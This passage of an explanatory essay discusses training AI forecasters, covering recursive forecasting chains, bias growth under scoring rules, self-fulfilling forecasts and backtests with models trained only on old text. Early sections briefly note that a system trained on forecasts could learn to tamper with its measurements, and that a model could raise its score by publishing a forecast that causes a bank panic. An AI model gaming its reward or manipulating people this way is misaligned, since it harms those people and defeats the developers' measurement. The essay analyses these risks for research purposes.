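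The developer also has to measure the outcome correctly. Suppose the question is which technique will best detect misbehaving models, and the developer plans to test techniques on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster then has a reason to recommend a technique that works on those models, even if it would miss misbehavior that arises unintentionally. Using the forecasts as a training target for another AI system makes this worse, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements.

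### How a small bias grows along the chain

A model's limited knowledge of elections introduces error only once, at the end of the chain. A bias that affects every answer is more harmful, because each answer adds the bias to a prediction that already contains it.

Arun describes a model that gets a small extra benefit, $b$ times its stated probability, from being optimistic. Let $m$ be the average next forecast that the model expects. Under the Brier score, the model chooses $p$ to maximise $-(p-m)^2+bp$, which gives

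$$p = m+\frac{b}{2}.$$

Every step adds the same amount. If $b$ is 0.02, each answer is 1 percentage point too high, and a chain of 12 monthly steps turns a true probability of 1% into 13%. Under the log score, the best answer satisfies

$$p-m = b\,p(1-p),$$

so at low probabilities each step multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it.

Arun describes this as linear growth under the Brier score and exponential growth under the log score. With the same $b$, the exponential growth is smaller. Each step adds at most $b/4$, and 12 steps raise a probability of 1% only to about 1.3%. This is another argument for using the log score for rare events.

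Training should correct the bias, because the forecasts drift predictably. Each forecast in the chain is on average 1 point higher than the next, which violates the martingale property. Arun expects the correction to be quick, but it will probably be slow because the penalty is so small. A 1-point error adds only 0.0001 to the Brier score, so all 12 steps together add 0.0012. If the developer compared the first forecast directly with the outcome, the 12-point error would add 0.0144, which is 12 times as much. Detecting the drift is also slow. If forecasts normally change by about 5 points a month, it takes roughly 96 independent revisions for a 1-point drift to reach statistical significance.

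### Forecasts that make themselves true

The argument for honesty also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a well-known model publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 10%, customers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it is 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Both forecasts are correct once published, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. If publishing 99% would raise the chance to 99%, the model could improve its expected score to 0.0099 by causing a panic.

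In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that the competitors will speed up, each company reads this and decides that it must speed up too, and the prediction comes true. This can happen under any scoring method that uses real outcomes. A recursive chain creates more opportunities for it because people may respond to each forecast in the series. The danger is greater if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

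Keeping the forecasts secret would help, but then nobody could use them. A developer could instead ask for forecasts of what would happen if nobody saw them. But once people have seen a forecast, no one can observe that outcome, so the last step would have no real answer.

### Objections and the lack of a test

One commenter on the post objected that myopia may be a useful safety property. A system that doesn't plan far ahead is less likely to pursue long-term goals of its own, and recursive forecasting is a way to build a far-sighted system from short-sighted parts. The commenter asked whether the claim was that developers could do this or that they should. Arun would presumably answer that people need reliable long-range forecasts to manage AI, but he doesn't weigh that benefit against the risk in the post.

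Another commenter suggested a simpler approach, training on events after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model has learned only from old text, the gap between the cutoff and the present could be several years. Where this is possible it seems better, because every forecast can be scored against a real outcome and no bias can build up along a chain. But it can't be used for forecasts that look further ahead than that gap. It is also unclear how such training would affect a myopic model, a concern raised in a reply to the comment.

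Arun reports no experiment, and there appears to be no published test of recursive forecasting since. A developer could test it on past questions that took a year to resolve. One copy of a model would train on monthly chains that end in the real outcome, and another would train on the outcome directly. If the chain-trained copy did nearly as well as the other on new one-year questions, that would be a reason to try longer chains. The comparison would also show whether bias builds up in practice.

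### A forecaster who passes every check and is wrong

Suppose 100 possible disasters each have a 25% chance of happening by 2060, and a forecaster correctly starts at 25% for all of them. In 2030 the forecaster tosses a coin for each one, and raises the forecast to 50% after heads or lowers it to zero after tails. In 2040 the forecaster tosses again for each one still at 50%, and moves it to 100% or zero.

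The forecaster answers every related question as if the coins decided the disasters, so the answers pass all ten consistency checks. The expected next forecast always equals the current one. Expected movement is 0.0625 in 2030 and 0.125 in 2040. The total, 0.1875, equals the initial uncertainty. The forecasts vary more as 2060 approaches, as Patton and Timmermann's test requires. In a recursive chain, the forecaster's losses before 2060 would equal those of someone who had received real evidence of the same strength.

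The coins have nothing to do with the disasters, so in 2060 the average Brier score is 0.375. Staying at 25% would have scored 0.1875, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Adding questions that resolve within a year would expose someone who tossed coins for everything, but not a forecaster who used real evidence on the short questions and coins on the distant ones.

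## Backtests with models that have read only old text

A developer could expose the coin-tossing forecaster by scoring its forecasts against real outcomes from decades later, and history already contains many such outcomes. The developer could train a language model only on text from before 1931, ask it how likely various events are by 1940, 1950 and 1960, and score every answer the same day. A test like this, on past questions whose answers the tester knows but the forecaster doesn't, is called a backtest. It is the only way to make new 30-year forecasts and score them without waiting 30 years.

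### Why a modern model can't pretend not to know

A modern model has read about old events together with what followed them, so when asked to predict an outcome, it can remember it instead. Researchers call this lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns about a company's loan announcement and, from later articles, that the share price then jumped. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 would be much cheaper than training one on only old text, but it would not remove this knowledge.

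Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, asked the model Llama 2 to predict companies' risks for 2020 from excerpts of 1,000 earnings calls held between September and November 2019, using only information available at the time of each call. The model named COVID-19, a term that did not exist when the calls took place, in 6.8% of its answers, and in 12.2% when it was not told to ignore later information. It also picked the winners of very close US House elections 70% to 80% of the time, although such results should be nearly unpredictable.

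Most leaks are harder to spot. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, some of which had resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs and some after. The models did much better on the earlier ones, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of that advantage overall and 33% on politics questions. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

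The earlier questions might just have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on later questions, whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data.

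Instructions work best when the question is directly about the fact the model should ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports a success rate of about 82.5% on such questions, but only 19.2% when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020. Many models answer 2021 because their training data covers the pandemic that delayed the games. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by having models first restate their cutoff and recall relevant facts with dates. The three models tested still got 29% to 41% of these indirect questions wrong.

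Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from using what it learned in training about later events. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. Restricting a model to an archive of old news doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out, no archive can remove what the model learned in training. The training data itself has to exclude text written after the forecast date.

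### Models with a real cutoff

Several groups have trained models this way. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | About 1.5 billion (chat version) | 7 billion tokens to 1999, another 65 billion by 2024 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
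| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Finance researchers built ChronoGPT to test trading strategies fairly. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained the first model on text from before 2000, then added later text year by year. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which describes the chat version, they asked each year's model to complete sentences about US presidents and major events. The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right when the answer came before their cutoff, and none when it came after. These results are good evidence against large leaks of later text, though a dozen famous facts can't rule out small ones. He and colleagues warn that some documents may carry the wrong date, and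 that the AI filter they used on the chat examples can make mistakes.

ChronoGPT's main forecasting test is predicting share returns one day ahead. But its 1999 model could now be tested on 25-year questions, because their deadlines have passed. This makes it more useful for long-range forecasting than the one-day test suggests.

Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a set of models with different historical cutoffs. A summary on the developer news site daily.dev says the models can't access later information because it isn't in their training data. The other historical projects show how hard it is to guarantee that training data contains no later information.

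Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM almost entirely from digitised books in Harvard's library. They removed modern library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes, but the model had still learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to multi-volume series published over many years, for which the catalogue gave only the year the series began. A volume of the House of Representatives' journal that mentions the 1964 act therefore passed the date filter as a work from 1789.

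Talkie's leaks are more serious for forecasting. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the model has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The fact that Germany was divided could by itself improve a model's answers to hundreds of questions about Europe after 1930.

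Luo and colleagues measured leaks by asking models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. They counted an answer as knowledge if it included at least one correct detail that was not in the question. The chat version of talkie met this standard for 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. One chat version of TypewriterLM met it for 20.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. Luo and colleagues did not test Ranke-4B.

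These low leak rates probably understate how many later events leaked into the training text, because the models fail to recall most of what that text contains. If TypewriterLM recalls a fifth of the events in its training text, then its 0.6% recall rate for later events suggests that about 3% of them leaked in. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is therefore harder to recall. It could also be lower, because some correct details may be lucky guesses.

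Stricter filters can also remove useful text. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained Polish models on text up to 1918 and looked for later dates as a sign of leaks. Some of those dates were references to the future, such as a 1908 loan due to be repaid by 1968 and a 1905 comic story set in 1953. A filter that deleted every mention of a later year would also delete forecasts people made at the time, which a model needs in order to learn how they thought about the future.

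### Surprise at later events

The main forecasting evidence so far is a measurement of how surprising later events are to talkie. Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They present this as an early attempt. Because of the way surprise is calculated, it is doubtful that the curve shows how forecasts get worse as they reach further into the future.

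A language model gives a probability to each successive token in a text. If it gave the actual token a probability of 1/2, that token adds 1 bit of surprise, and if it gave 1/1,000, the token adds about 10 bits. For a description with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and a length of $B$ bytes (about one per letter in English),

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

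The total mixes two things. Roughly,

$$-\log_2 P(\text{description}) = -\log_2 P(\text{event})-\log_2 P(\text{wording}\mid\text{event}).$$

Only the first term on the right concerns forecasting. A model trained on text up to 1930 might have given a 50% chance to someone launching a satellite by 1960, and still have given the word "Sputnik" a high surprise score. "Germany invades France" contains only familiar words and describes something that had happened before, so it could get a low surprise score even from a model that gave another invasion a very low probability.

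The wording probably matters far more. Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement with events from Wikipedia, and talkie's average surprise rose from 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.61 after it, or by about 47 bits for a 100-byte description. Lowering the probability of an event from 50% to 0.1% would add only 9 bits. The rest would have to come from new words, names and details that nobody would expect a forecaster to predict.

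Kocur's Polish models had a surprisal about 3.1 bits per byte higher on vocabulary from after 1918 than on older vocabulary in matching sentences, while modern Polish models showed no such gap. If the gap were the same for talkie, new words would need to make up only 15% of the text to account for its whole rise.

Two other results from Luo and colleagues suggest that surprise mostly reflects whether a model has read about an event. First, surprise begins to rise shortly before the cutoff, perhaps because books take years to cover new events. Second, the surprise of a modern model, Llama 3.1, was 42% higher for events after its 2023 cutoff than for earlier ones. Talkie's increase was 41%, although its later events span 95 years instead of about two. If distance from the cutoff were the main cause, Llama's increase should have been much smaller than Talkie's, though Llama's figure rests on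 only 38 events.

Surprise also can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because all the descriptions are of events that happened. A model that gave a high probability to every imaginable invention and war would show less surprise at the list than a sensible model would. Scoring forecasts properly requires questions that could have resolved no, including many that did resolve no.

No published study appears to score these models' probabilities on dated questions about later decades. Luo and colleagues list such forecasting as future work, and Levine and colleagues plan to measure how accuracy changes with model size and horizon. According to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, researchers from Zurich and Mannheim have presented work on historical models, with election forecasting among its aims.

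### Weak models and hindsight in the questions

If talkie forecast 1960 badly, it would be hard to tell whether 1960 was unpredictable or talkie was a poor forecaster. On a test of difficult school science questions, most with four options, TypewriterLM gets 27.9% right, barely better than guessing. Talkie gets 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, gets 51.6%.

Models trained only on old text are weak partly because such text is scarce and of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is another way for later information to leak into the training data. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could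 collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would help, but it would still be far weaker than the models people now use for forecasting.

A trend across model sizes would be more informative than one model's score. If larger models trained on the same old text did better on 5-year questions but no better on 25-year ones, that would suggest a limit on how far ahead anyone could forecast from that text. If they improved on both, poor scores on the 25-year questions would more likely be due to the weakness of current models.

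Questions written with hindsight are a problem here too. Someone writing them today knows that the atomic bomb and the Berlin Wall mattered, and is unlikely to ask about the many things people feared in 1930 that never happened. A model could then score well by answering yes to any question about a dramatic event. Hindsight can also affect the training text. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of an archive of old financial news that covers only companies that survived. Even if every article predated the cutoff, a model trained on them would learn to be too optimistic about small companies. Libraries may similarly have kept and digitised more books by people whose ideas later proved important.

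### One history

The answers to hundreds of questions about 1930 to 1960 depend on the same few large shocks, including the Depression, the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. A model that predicted a second world war, even for a bad reason, would probably do well on questions about borders, government debt, aircraft production and the end of empires.

As with questions about 2050, adding more of them hardly helps. If the scores on any two of $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the questions are worth only

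$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 500 questions are worth about 19, and 5,000 are worth about 20.

More cutoffs help only if the periods after them don't overlap. Ranke-4B has five cutoffs, but at most two of its 25-year test periods don't overlap, such as 1914–1938 and 1940–1964. The periods after its 1929, 1933 and 1939 cutoffs all include most or all of the Second World War. Cutoffs at the end of 1913, 1938, 1963 and 1988 would give four separate periods, but none of the four projects has a cutoff between 1946 and 1999. Copyright makes that gap hard to fill. Levine and colleagues chose 1930 because it is the public-domain cutoff in the United States.

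### A better test

A better test would train models in the same way at each of those four cutoffs, with similar amounts of text, so that differences in their scores wouldn't just reflect better training data. Researchers would use a fixed rule to choose questions from sources of the time before anyone looked up the answers. For the 1938 model, they could take every series in a statistical yearbook and ask whether it would be higher in 1963, then add questions about every disputed border and every technical advance that a set of magazines predicted that year. This would bring back the forgotten worries and failed inventions. It would leave out things nobody had imagined, but today's forecasters can't ask about such things either.

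Each question would have deadlines at 1, 5, 10 and 25 years, as in the human forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Researchers would compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" after the same question:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

Both answers follow the same question, so unfamiliar words no longer count directly against the model, though they may still confuse it. Reading off probabilities also suits these models better than conversation. In *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930, talkie beat much larger modern models when researchers scored the probabilities it gave to possible answers. But historical models did worse than commercial ones when they had to write the answers themselves. Talkie's chat version is also riskier to use than the original model, because modern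 Claude models helped train it.

Comparing the models with three simple rules (predict no change, continue the trend, or use the base rate from before the cutoff) would show whether they had learned anything useful. Comparing them with a model of the same design trained on modern text would show how much hindsight helps. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a study of share trading, hindsight raised one model's Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) from 3.20 to 3.65. He et al. judged the effect modest in their own trading tests. Both results come from trading, so researchers would have to measure the effect again for 25-year questions.

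Researchers could look for leaks by adding questions that nobody should be able to answer, such as who won each of 200 very close elections after the cutoff. If the model got more than about 57% right, that would suggest a leak. But if only 2% of the results had leaked, expected accuracy would be 51%, so the check would miss the leak. Researchers would therefore also need to ask the model directly about the few events that affect the most questions.

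The same set-up could test whether training on short questions improves long-range forecasts. Researchers could take two copies of a model with a 1920 cutoff and train one on questions about 1921 that resolved within a month. They could then ask both copies about the 25 years starting in 1922. The same experiment with current models could not produce results before the 2050s. The test would be worth running even with weak models, because both copies would have the same weaknesses.

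The result might not apply to a modern model, which has read far more and may learn different things from the same training. The coming decades may also be harder or easier to predict than any of the four test periods, and four is too few to show how much predictability varies. Some forecasts can't be usefully tested on past questions. For example, every past question about human extinction resolved no, because nobody would have survived to score a yes, so a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero has a perfect record.

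Backtests could also become less reliable as researchers reuse the same historical periods. If they try 100 training methods on the same four periods and keep the best, that method may just happen to suit those periods. They could hold one period back for a final check, but it is no longer an independent test once they use it to choose between methods.
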